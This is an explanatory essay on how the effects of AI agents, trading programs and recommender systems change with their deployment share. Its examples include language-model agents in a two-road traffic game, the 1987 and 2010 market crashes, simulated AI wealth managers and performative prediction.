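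About 96 percent of the agents now used the same road. They avoided the other road, which was nearly empty, apparently because they expected everyone else to take it. When 47 agents were on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes and could have cut this to 26.4 if it alone had switched. Few tried to switch, and those that reached the empty road usually went back the next day. The pattern was still there after 100 rounds.

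The warning was reasonable advice for one driver if many others were going to rush to the empty road. It failed because every driver received it and responded the same way. The agents would have done much better by ignoring both the warning and their own experience and flipping coins independently, which would have given an average of 60.8 minutes.

### How many drivers receive the message

Ezaki and colleagues also varied how many agents in a group of 20 received the warning, while the rest got only the previous day's travel times. The typical average journey took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five agents warned, 69 with ten, 80 with 15, and 95 with all 20. A trial that warned a quarter of the agents would have shown a benefit, but expanding the warning to everyone would then have added 30 minutes to the average journey.

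Two opposite habits cancelled each other out. About 70 percent of the agents that saw only travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, compared with about 4 percent of those that saw the warning. If those rates hold, the roads are balanced when about 30 percent of agents receive the warning. The actual results were somewhat worse than this calculation because the split varied from day to day.

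Navigation apps could produce a similar curve as more drivers adopt them. Suppose 60 percent of drivers take one of the two roads out of habit and 40 percent take the other, and an app sends all its users to the normally emptier road. If drivers on both roads are equally likely to use the app, the average travel time is 61.6 minutes with no users, falls to 60 when a sixth of drivers use it, returns to 61.6 when a third do, and reaches 100 if everyone does. A real app can respond to live traffic and divide its users between routes, so a competent one should avoid the 100-minute result. An early trial would be a poor test of whether it does, because even the crude app in this example reduces the average time at first.

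Whether better information helps can also depend on who receives it. Reporting both roads' travel times made the language-model agents spread out more evenly than they did with no message. But the same report made a well-balanced group of simulated commuters, who learned from travel times by a standard rule, swing between the roads. The average distance of a road's share from one half rose from 0.06 to 0.44. A navigation message tested on one kind of driver may therefore fail with another.

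### Sharing the roads with people

People handled the warning much better. Ezaki and colleagues paid 240 people to play in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter travel times. Groups that received the warning averaged 61.8 minutes and groups that saw only the travel times averaged 62.0, both about what choosing by coin flip would give. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, which may be why traffic stayed balanced between the roads.

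The researchers then put another 240 people into 24 groups of 20, each a mix of people and AI agents. All the players saw the warning. The people knew that some of the other players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Agents among 20 players | Average time for everyone | For people | For agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | 61.8 min | – |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
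| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |
| 20 | about 96 min | – | about 96 min |

Replacing half of the people with agents made almost no difference to the group average, but replacing the last five people raised it by about 25 minutes. Someone who increased the share of agents to 50 percent in careful steps, watching only the average, would have seen no sign of trouble.

The people kept the average low by taking the road that the agents avoided. They chose it 65 percent of the time with five agents, 83 percent with ten, and 91 percent with 15. In groups with 15 agents, practice raised this from 62 percent in the first few rounds to 95 percent in the last ten. People did not need to know how many agents there were to do this. When agents made up a quarter of the players, people guessed 63 percent on average.

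But people could compensate only up to a point. If 15 agents take one road, the most balanced split that five people can produce is 15:5. The formula then gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, an average of 70. The actual results were close to this, so the people had done nearly all they could. When agents make up more than half of the total and all choose the same road, they will crowd it whatever anyone else does.

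Most of the delay fell on the agents. With 15 agents, their journeys took almost twice as long as the people's. If real agents behaved this way, their owners would bear the delay, and some might stop delegating. With five agents, there was no difference between agents and people, so early customers would have no reason to complain. With ten agents, the delay was unequal but the group average still looked fine, so a regulator who checked only the average would miss the problem.

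The top and bottom rows of the table may not be directly comparable with the others, because the groups with only people or only agents ran at different times from the mixed groups. The people also had a cash bonus and a time limit, while the agents had neither. Within the mixed groups, the imbalance between the roads grew with the number of agents in all eight sets of groups, but some sets shared recruitment periods, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent sets would be. The general pattern still seems fairly secure, since much of it follows from simple arithmetic once the agents all avoid the same road.

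### Other models and reasoning settings

Other agents won't necessarily all avoid the same road. Ezaki and colleagues repeated the all-agent experiment with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The warning made both models more likely to avoid the recommended road, but it raised average travel time by only about 3 minutes with Claude and 5 with Gemini, and neither model settled on a single road.

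Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered also helped. When it was given the warning, a little reasoning cut its average from 91.5 minutes to 70.0, and more reasoning cut it to 74.7. But more capable agents won't necessarily solve the problem themselves. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, locked onto one road in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, five with the warning and five without, and averaged around 90 minutes in both cases. It didn't lock onto one road when its reasoning was turned off.

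One of two alternative wordings of the warning reduced the average to 83 minutes, and adding the previous day's travel times to the original warning reduced it to 86. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react to the same information, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other. Real roads are seldom identical, and real travellers can leave earlier or stay at home. I would therefore not use the 95-minute figure to predict how agents will affect traffic. It is better evidence that a small change in a shared message can have a large effect on a population of copies, which testing one copy would not reveal.

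The experiment didn't include groups that mixed different models. Mixing might spread the models across the roads, as people's different habits seemed to do, but it might not, because the warning pushed all three companies' models in the same direction.

### The ratio of capacity to population

The two-road game has enough room for everyone if they spread out. When there isn't enough room, agents have to take turns. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven small language models that repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points. The resource had room for one to six of them and overloaded if too many tried to use it.

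Johnson compared agents at several levels of sophistication. At the simplest level, each agent tried to use the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, so with two places for seven agents, each tried two sevenths of the time. At the higher levels, the agents were different language models that adapted to rewards, and in one version they also formed groups.

The best level of sophistication depended on the ratio of places to agents. When there was room for less than about half of the agents, coin flips caused the fewest overloads. When there was room for more than about 60 percent, the most sophisticated agents caused almost none. With one place for seven agents, coin flips overload the resource about 26 percent of the time. The sophisticated agents that formed groups overloaded it 91.5 percent of the time. With five places, coin flips overload it about 36 percent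 of the time.

Johnson attributes this to the size of the groups the agents formed. They typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. A group of three fits into five places but not into two. When capacity was ample, the same grouping left some places empty, because usually only three or four agents used the resource.

The comparison is a little unfair to the language models. Johnson calculated the coin-flip results instead of running a model, and set the coins' probability using the capacity, which the language models were not given. Johnson also added the code that formed the groups. The models were tiny by current standards, although Johnson argues that devices without a reliable connection would have to use small ones.

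An earlier experiment partly answers the objection about capacity. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave groups of three or four agents a similar choice and told them both the capacity and the number of players. Larger models overloaded the resource 72.5 percent of the time and smaller ones 53.8 percent. Random choices would have overloaded it about 26 percent of the time with one place for three agents, and 31 percent with two places for four. Knowing the capacity was evidently not enough to prevent frequent overloading. The comparison between larger and smaller models is weaker evidence, because other conditions also varied between runs and several of the models were already old.

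If these results hold for larger systems, a fleet that behaves well could start behaving badly just because it grows. When seven electric cars share five chargers, the ratio of chargers to cars is 0.71, a level at which Johnson's sophisticated agents did well. If the fleet grows to 18 cars and nobody adds chargers, the ratio falls to 0.28, where they did worse than coin flips. A successful pilot with plenty of chargers would give little warning of this, but the owner could calculate the ratio in advance and add chargers as the fleet grows.

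A central dispatcher could avoid much of the problem by assigning chargers or roads. In the two-road game, a dispatcher who controlled all 20 commuters would send ten down each road and achieve the 60-minute minimum every day. Saturation could then be better than a low share, because the dispatcher would have more cars to coordinate. This is easiest if one company runs the whole fleet, which conflicts with dividing a city among operators to contain shared faults. To get both benefits, separate operators would have to agree on how to share the roads and chargers.

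## Trading programs that react to prices they move

In the two-road game, each agent reacted to crowding that it had helped to cause the day before. A trading program can react within a second to a price change it helped to cause. Suppose many investors use programs that sell shares after the price falls, to limit their losses. A small drop can then become a large one, because each round of selling lowers the price further and triggers more selling.

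### Loop gain and critical share

Loop gain, written κ, is the further movement that the programs' reaction adds for each unit of initial movement. If some piece of news lowers the price by 1 percent, the programs' selling lowers it by another κ percent. They react to that fall too, which adds κ² percent, and so on. The total movement is

initial movement × (1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + …) = initial movement / (1 − κ)

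if κ is below 1. When κ is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives a formula for the loop gain that simplifies to κ = pελ. Here p is the share of the market that the programs own, ε is the percentage of their shares that they sell after a 1 percent fall, and λ is the percentage by which the price falls when somebody sells 1 percent of the market. If ε and λ stay fixed, the loop gain is proportional to the deployment share, p.

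With the invented values ε = 2 and λ = 1, the loop gain is 2p and the critical share is 50 percent.

| Programs' share of the market | Loop gain | Total fall after an initial 1% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 1.04% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 2% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 5% |
| 47.5% | 0.95 | 20% |
| 50% or more | 1 or more | No limit in this model |

Raising the programs' share from 2 to 25 percent adds about one percentage point to the fall in price, while raising it from 40 to 47.5 percent adds 15 points. Above the critical share, a real price wouldn't fall forever, because the programs would run out of shares to sell, somebody would decide the stock was cheap and buy it, or the exchange would stop trading.

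At a 2 percent share, the programs make price movements about 4 percent larger. Detecting this in daily prices would take more than four years, even if nothing else changed the market's volatility. A quicker method is to read ε from the programs' rules, estimate λ from how prices respond to large orders, and calculate the critical share as 1/(ελ).

That calculation assumes that λ stays the same as the programs spread, which is doubtful. Somebody has to buy what the programs sell, and the programs may be replacing the people who used to buy after a fall. Suppose λ is instead 1/(1 − p), so that prices move more easily as the other traders become scarcer. The total fall at a 2 percent share is still 1.04 percent, but the critical share drops from 50 percent to 33 percent.

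The critical share can also change from day to day. In the table's market, programs that own a quarter of the market double an initial fall on an ordinary day. If half of the usual buyers are too frightened to buy, λ might double, and the loop gain would reach 1 without any change in the programs or their share.

Programs that buy after a fall dampen it, because their ε is negative. With a loop gain of −0.5, an initial fall of 1 percent shrinks to 0.67 percent. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the language models that brought prices closer to their true value were of this kind, as long as their information was sound. Prices could swing less in a market full of such programs than in one with a few of them.

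### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The best-known selling rule of this kind is portfolio insurance, which large investors used in the 1980s. Ruder (1988), then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described it in testimony as a way to control the market risk of a broad portfolio. Investors typically sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, as their portfolios lost value.

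A simplified version shows why it appealed to investors. Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $80 million. Its cushion is $20 million, and its rule is to keep three times the cushion, or $60 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 10 percent, the fund loses $6 million and its cushion shrinks to $14 million. It should now hold $42 million in shares, so it sells $12 million of the $54 million it has left.

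The rule works well for a single fund, whose value stays above $80 million unless shares drop by more than a third before it can sell. But the rule makes the fund sell 2 percent of its shares for every 1 percent fall in their price, a ratio shown as ε in the table. It also depends on someone buying those shares at about the current price, which becomes less likely as more funds follow the same rule.

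Portfolio insurance imitated a put option, a contract that pays out when prices fall, by selling after prices fell and buying back after they rose. Trading this way loses money, but promoters of the strategy expected to lose less than an option would cost. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), set up by President Reagan after the 1987 crash, found that investors were hedging $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way. A task force member recalls this figure in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* and blames the firms that sold the strategy to too many investors.

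On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by 23 percent. According to GAO (1988), the auditing agency of the US Congress, only the two-day fall of October 1929 was comparable. Financial History (2018) reports that Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, a portfolio insurer acting for General Motors' $33 billion fund, sold 13 blocks of 2 million shares each that day, for almost $1.1 billion in total, and stopped at 2 p.m.

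Grossman (1987) had given a warning four months earlier in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, a paper for a June 1987 conference. He pointed out that a real put option and an imitation one don't give the market the same information. If many investors buy options on an exchange, the price of options rises, which shows everyone that demand for protection is high. Traders who might buy shares in a fall can then set money aside. An investor who plans to imitate an option by selling later gives no such signal, so those traders are unprepared when the selling starts.

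In the formula's terms, nobody knew p, and not knowing it made λ larger. A regulator today might not know p for AI trading agents either, because an agent's order looks like any other order.

How much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash is still uncertain. GAO put the losses over the first 19 days of October at about 34 percent of the market's value, or almost $1 trillion, which implies that shares had been worth about $3 trillion. The insured portfolios were therefore only 2 to 3 percent of the market. With the values of ε and λ in the table, they would have made the fall about 5 percent larger. At a 2.5 percent share, they would have doubled it only if λ had been 10, meaning that selling 1 percent of the market lowered prices by 10 percent. An effect that large would be far from normal, though it is conceivable on a day when most buyers had disappeared.

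Ruder attributed the initial decline to investors' changing views of the economy. He called selling by institutions the largest direct factor in the opening fall on 19 October, and blamed the free fall in the last hour mainly on panic selling and a lack of buyers. In his account, institutions' rapid sales of shares and futures worsened the decline but were not its only cause.

Some economists doubted that computerised selling mattered much. Grossman (1988), in *Program Trading and Market Volatility*, examined ten months of daily data and found no relation between volatility and the intensity of program trading (buying or selling whole baskets of shares at once). Furbush, in *Program Trading in Context*, thought the idea that such trading causes volatility or crashes was a popular myth.

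Daily data are good evidence about ordinary days. But if the loop gain is 0.05 on an ordinary day, a researcher should expect to find almost no effect, and the same programs could still be dangerous on the one day when buyers vanish. Portfolio insurance seems most likely to have deepened the 1987 crash without starting it, though nobody has been able to determine by how much.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

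The 1987 fall took all day, but on 6 May 2010 the Dow dropped by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. About $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe.

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together and published their final findings on 30 September 2010. The findings are available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The table is based on the passages from the findings that Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*.

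| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. They are worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Fast trading firms and others buy them at first, but the price drops rapidly. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. The exchange pauses trading in the E-mini. |
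| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then begins to recover. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the drop, and most shares have recovered. |

The fund company wanted to protect shares it owned, much as a portfolio insurer would have. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This is a reasonable way to avoid swamping a market if high volume means many people want to buy, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. CNNMoney reports that the program sent more sell orders as volume rose.

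The rule has a loop gain of its own. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, counting the first sale. Those trades add k to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09k contracts in the next minute. If k is 5, the gain is 0.45 and the extra selling dies out. If k is 12, the gain is 1.08, and the program keeps selling faster in response to trading it caused. These values of k are invented, but they show how a rule that is safe when most buyers are long-term investors could become unsafe when most buyers resell quickly.

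Other automatic reactions spread the fall in prices from futures to shares. Some traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares at the same time, to profit from the difference in price. The falling share prices triggered stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops below a set level. Many of these orders came from ordinary investors, and there were almost no buyers for them.

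### What the fast traders did

Many people suspected high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and seldom hold much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classified as high-frequency traders the 16 most active of the accounts that kept buying and selling while holding little. These 16 accounted for about 34 percent of trading volume on the three earlier days and 29 percent on the day of the crash.

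The researchers then measured how each group's holdings changed with the price from second to second. High-frequency traders tended to buy while the price was rising and sell while it was falling, and this pattern was statistically the same during the crash as before it. Slower intermediaries usually did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, or about 6,000 with the slower intermediaries included. The fund company's order was less than 2 percent of that day's trading, by the paper's volume figures, but more than 12 times what all these traders were willing to hold. A regulator who compared the order with daily volume would have thought it harmless.

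Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell much further. They probably made the worst moments of the crash worse by trading as they always did, though they didn't start it or panic. The study can't show how much worse, because prices and holdings influence each other. Still, this is a clear case of programs behaving as usual while their effect on the market changed.

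*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that when a single share's price moved sharply, high-frequency traders usually bought what others were rushing to sell, or sold what others were rushing to buy. It found little sign that they caused such movements. When several shares jumped at once, however, high-frequency traders added more to the pressure than they absorbed.

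This pattern makes sense for a firm that can bear only limited losses. Buying one falling stock out of a hundred is a small risk, and gains elsewhere can offset a loss. If all hundred fall together, buying them could take a hundred times as much money, and the losses would probably come at the same time. A study of only isolated jumps would therefore have shown fast traders calming the market and misled readers about how they would act in a general fall.

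Even the reassuring half of this result may depend on how quickly the price moves. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) examined 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency traders significantly worsened extreme price movements lasting 1.5 seconds, while slower traders helped prices recover.

### Trading pauses

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading after a large or sudden price movement. The pause interrupts the loop in which each round of selling triggers the next, and gives buyers time to return. It may also lower λ in the formula when trading resumes.

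The pause that stopped trading in the E-mini was designed for such cascades. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it triggers when waiting orders would push the price outside a range of 6 index points, about half a percent at the time. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't execute any. The exchange then reopens the market with an auction.

A five-second pause is long for a program that reacts in milliseconds, though too short for most people to form an opinion about the economy. The price stabilised as soon as trading resumed, which suggests that the pause helped. But this is only one episode, and the selling might have been about to end anyway.

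The pause in the E-mini also didn't protect individual shares, some of which kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. In May 2010, the SEC said it was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. Such pauses address that problem, but a feedback loop can involve any group of markets linked by the same traders. Investors who expect a pause may also sell before it starts.

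### A simulation of automated wealth management

Portfolio insurance needed specialists and large clients, but AI agents could now give millions of small investors something similar. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, in which 22 percent had used AI tools to help with portfolio decisions.

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage part of people's savings. The simulation took its underlying price movements from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. Half of the agents cut their clients' shareholdings when the market became more volatile. Thirty percent halved a client's shareholdings after a loss of more than 15 percent. The agents checked these rules every day and traded immediately. Clients consulted them more often after large price movements.

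Kohli's main measure is how far the agents themselves pushed down the share index over five days, in the worst 1 percent of periods. The fall was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they managed 15 percent. Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5 percent a year without agents to 19.7 percent when they managed 15 percent of the market, so a supervisor who watched volatility would not have noticed the larger falls.

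However, when the agents' share became 15 times as large, losses became only 3.5 times as large. Multiplying the 62 basis points measured at a 1 percent share by 15 would have overestimated the losses at 930 basis points, more than four times the simulated result.

The simulation also had no critical share within the range that Kohli tested, because of its rule for how orders move prices. In the earlier example, selling twice as much lowers the price twice as far. In Kohli's main model, the effect grows with the square root of the amount, so an order has to be four times as large to move the price twice as far. Each extra sale lowers the price less than the one before, so the loop gain shrinks as the selling builds up, and the cascade ends on its own.

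When Kohli made the effect proportional and gave every agent automatic selling rules, losses rose from 308 basis points at a 5 percent share to 1,052 at 20 percent. The estimated loop gain was still 0.06, far below 1. Most of the losses evidently came from agents selling at the same time in response to the same signal, and much less from agents reacting to price falls they had caused.

### Shared rules and shared models

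In Kohli's simulation, spreading clients among more AI companies hardly affected market-wide losses. Replacing today's concentrated mix of chatbot companies with ten equally popular ones changed these losses by 0.2 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 percent either way. The agents' opinions were mostly about which stocks were better than others. If they all preferred one stock to another, they sold the second to buy the first, and the index hardly moved. The index fell when the automatic rules made many agents sell everything at once.

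Changing those rules made much more difference. Giving agents different thresholds cut the losses by 52 percent, and spreading each sale over five days cut them by 24 percent. Combining these changes with a cap on the agents' trading in busy periods cut losses by 63 percent, with no measurable cost to clients. The AI agents, which checked every day, caused losses 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as a conventional automated adviser that gave the same investment advice but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

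The number of companies did matter when one company's model was wrong. Kohli gave every agent that used one company's model the same falsely pessimistic view for five days. The index fell by up to 105 basis points when that company served 80 percent of clients, and by 19 when it served 10 percent. Diversity among models therefore protects against one bad model, but protection against a general rush to sell comes from agents following different selling rules.

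Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The simulated index had fallen by 39.7 percent in the 2020 crash, and the agents deepened that fall by another 8.6 percentage points. But they made the low point of the 2008 crisis about 1.5 points less severe, because prices fell slowly enough for them to sell early and start buying again before the bottom. Selling rules seem to be most dangerous in a fast crash, which is also when people have the least time to intervene.

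These results are more useful for comparing precautions than for predicting losses, since AI agents don't yet manage enough money to check them. The model represents everyone else in the market only through its rule for price movements. It includes no traders who see a wave of automatic selling coming and either wait with cash or sell first. The square-root rule makes selling more damaging as volatility rises, but it doesn't let nearly all buy orders disappear, as they did on 6 May 2010. The fact that this model has no critical share is therefore weak evidence that real markets don't have one.

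### Language models as traders

Kohli's agents follow fixed formulas, whereas a language model might delay a trade, buy when prices look low or reverse an earlier decision. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how three recent models trade, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that make the same decisions. One experiment started with a crash the size of the one in 2010. Adding 400 agents based on a model that sells when prices fall deepened the crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

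If a simple loop caused all of the extra fall, the agents' loop gain was about 0.47. If gain is proportional to the number of agents, about 850 agents would bring it to 1, although Kohli's results suggest that it could rise more slowly. Automatic trading halts and firm loss limits removed the extra fall when they operated outside the language model and didn't wait for it to respond. A model that held its shares or bought more during a crash would not have deepened it.

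Economists usually describe herding as copying other traders and ignoring one's own information. Agents can join a cascade without herding in this sense, because copies of an agent that ignore one another will still sell together if they follow the same selling rule. An experiment that compares how often people and language models copy others would therefore not measure one of the main risks. A population of models could herd less than people and still be more likely to sell all at once.

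Kohli cites a study in which language models' forecasts of share returns extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. An agent that acted on such forecasts would buy after rises and sell after falls, so its loop gain would be positive.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models don't reliably make the same decision twice from the same information. This randomness doesn't necessarily keep copies from selling together. When Kohli added independent noise to each agent's opinions, the agents traded far more, and at the highest noise level market-wide losses rose by 12 percent. The noise changed which shares the agents preferred but left their automatic selling rules synchronised.

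Most tests of trading agents can't reveal any of this. A common method is the backtest, in which an agent trades on a recording of past prices. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested complete trading agents and found that only 47 reported explicit transaction costs. Including those costs makes the estimated profit more realistic, but the recorded prices still don't respond to the agent's orders. The loop gain in a backtest is therefore zero, however many copies of the agent the developer plans to sell.

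## Recommender systems that learn from behaviour they have shaped

Recommender systems learn from clicks that partly reflect what earlier versions showed people. The system ranks songs, videos or products, and people mostly choose from those near the top. Their choices become training data for the system that produces the next ranking. A song that ranked high last week by luck therefore looks more popular this week, whether or not people like it more.

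For a recommender system, the deployment share is the fraction of choices that follow its recommendations. When a company tests a new version on 5 percent of its users, the new version's share is at most 5 percent, even if everyone else follows the old version's recommendations.

### Two equally good songs

Suppose people like songs A and B equally, but A happened to get 51 percent of last week's plays. A fraction p of listeners play whatever the system recommends. The rest choose for themselves, and half of them choose each song. The system retrains every week on the latest plays and favours the leader by a little more than its lead justifies. If A's share of plays was x, the system recommends A to this fraction of listeners:

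x² / [x² + (1 − x)²]

This hypothetical rule gives an item with 51 percent of plays 52 percent of recommendations. It is a mild version of always giving the top spot to the highest-scoring item.

| Listeners who follow recommendations | A's share of plays after 1 week | After 5 weeks | After 10 weeks | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 25% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
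| 60% | 51.2% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 72% |
| 80% | 51.6% | 60.2% | 87.7% | 89% |
| 100% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 100.0% | 100% |

While A's lead is small, each retraining multiplies it by about 2p, where p is the deployment share. This multiplier is the loop gain, and it reaches 1 at the critical share of 50 percent. Below that share, leads that arise by chance shrink, so a developer who watched a trial at 5 or 25 percent would conclude that the system corrects them.

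A song that gets ahead by luck can even stay ahead of one that listeners prefer. If listeners who choose for themselves preferred B by 52 to 48, A's early lead would still leave it with 88 percent of plays at an 80 percent share. But the outcome depends heavily on the ranking rule. If the system recommended each song in exact proportion to its past plays, the loop gain would be p, and A's lead would not grow at any share.

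### Simulations with many people and items

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 people with fixed tastes, where ten new items arrive each round. It measures the similarity of two people's choices as the number of items both have chosen divided by the number at least one of them has chosen. Two people who have each watched ten films, five of them in common, score 5/15, or one third.

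Some similarity is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each system with an ideal one that knew what everyone would enjoy. When a system trained only once, choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When it retrained every round, choices became more similar than under the ideal system, without a matching increase in benefit to people. This happened with every method except random recommendation. The people who benefited least also tended to become the most like their nearest neighbours, so an average could hide who was losing out.

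Everyone in those communities used the recommender. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, 2026) varied from 0 to 100 percent the probability that a choice follows a recommendation. They started eight recommender systems on real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, then simulated two years of choices with monthly retraining. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item is equally popular and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all choices.

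In the Amazon data, concentration generally rose with adoption, and under one system it rose from 0.71 to 0.95. As adoption of that system rose from 20 to 80 percent, purchases of coffee, the most popular item in the comparison, increased by 36 percent, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86 percent. In the Last.fm data, the changes were much smaller, and concentration under most systems peaked at intermediate adoption. The method that recommends items similar to a person's earlier choices produced its greatest variety in that data at full adoption. A partial rollout could therefore make such a system look worse than it would be at saturation.

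Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each person's choices became less varied over time. It is less clear that recommendations caused this, because the decline was similar at every adoption rate. The model assumes that 80 percent of the items people consider on their own are either generally popular or ones they have chosen before, which could narrow their choices even without a recommender.

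The choice of recommender system also mattered in an earlier simulation. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), one system made customers' purchases up to 110 percent more similar as adoption approached 100 percent, while another barely changed how concentrated purchases were.

AI shopping agents could raise a recommender's share of purchases higher than human shoppers would. People sometimes ignore the first result, which weakens the feedback loop in which the recommender learns from purchases it influenced. An agent that always bought the first result would not weaken the loop in this way. But an agent could search the whole catalogue and ignore the shop's ranking, which would lower the recommender's share. The effect probably depends on whether agents rely on the shop's ranking or make their own, and on how similar the agents' rankings are to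 one another.

People's tastes can also change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a person whose interest in a topic rises after they click on it and falls when they ignore it. The person clicks half the time at an interest level of 0 and 73 percent of the time at a level of 1, so interest that has reached 1 is much more likely to rise again than to fall. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in a topic that the system keeps showing eventually drifts to one extreme or the other.

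In this model, a system that predicts interest perfectly and always shows the top items generally causes the fastest drift. Random recommendations also cause drift, but slowly. A steady supply of new items can prevent drift by limiting how often the system shows each one. A more accurate system could therefore perform better in a short test but cause more harm over a year. This result depends on interest reinforcing itself, but people also get bored. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the real dynamics of people's interests are usually unknown.

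### Predictions that change what they predict

Lending can create the same kind of loop. A bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes.

In an invented example, the default rate is 5 percent plus half the rate the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 5 percent, 7.5 percent of customers default. It retrains its model and predicts 7.5 percent, and then 8.75 percent default. With repeated retraining, the predicted and actual rates both approach 10 percent, where they match. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

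They prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. β limits how much a shift in the data can change the model during training, and γ measures how steeply the training penalty rises as the model moves away from its best fit. People's reaction to the model therefore has to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine that best fit. The theorem also requires the training penalty to be smooth and to curve upwards everywhere.

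The left side of the condition is an upper limit on the loop gain. If the bank minimises squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition holds when the default rate moves by less than one point for each one-point change in the prediction. In the example it moves by half a point, so retraining settles. When the condition fails, retraining sometimes still settles, but it may never do so.

The condition doesn't include deployment share, but ε will often depend on it. A small lender's model barely affects defaults across the country, but the same model could affect them a lot if every lender used it. If ε were 1.2 at saturation and proportional to share, the theorem would guarantee stability only below a share of about 83 percent.

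A stable model can still do harm. When the bank's predictions settle at 10 percent, they are accurate on average, but half of the defaults happen only because of how the bank responds to its predictions. A regulator who compared predictions with outcomes would not detect this harm.

Some loops have no single stable model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, like the AI agents that switched roads every day. Such sudden responses occur in practice because institutions use cut-offs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin schools, where students' chance of graduating jumps if their predicted chance falls just below the cut-off for extra help.

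Farina and Perdomo prove that, however people respond, a system can avoid this problem by choosing at random among the successive models that a suitable learning algorithm produces. In the alternating example, if the algorithm updates in small enough steps, its predictions end up near one half. They no longer swing between extremes, but each is still wrong by about one half.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that when several decision-makers predict the same outcome and update too aggressively, their predictions can become unstable and even chaotic. A lender that tested its update rule alone could miss this instability. But *Performative Power* (2022) argues that competition and outside options reduce a firm's ability to steer people, so competition between services may weaken each one's feedback loop.

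### Why a test on a few users can mislead

Companies usually evaluate a new recommender with an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and compares them with the rest. The comparison predicts the effect of a full launch only if the groups don't affect each other. Shared training data, competition and the supply of items can each cause one group to affect the other, which can bias the result in either direction.

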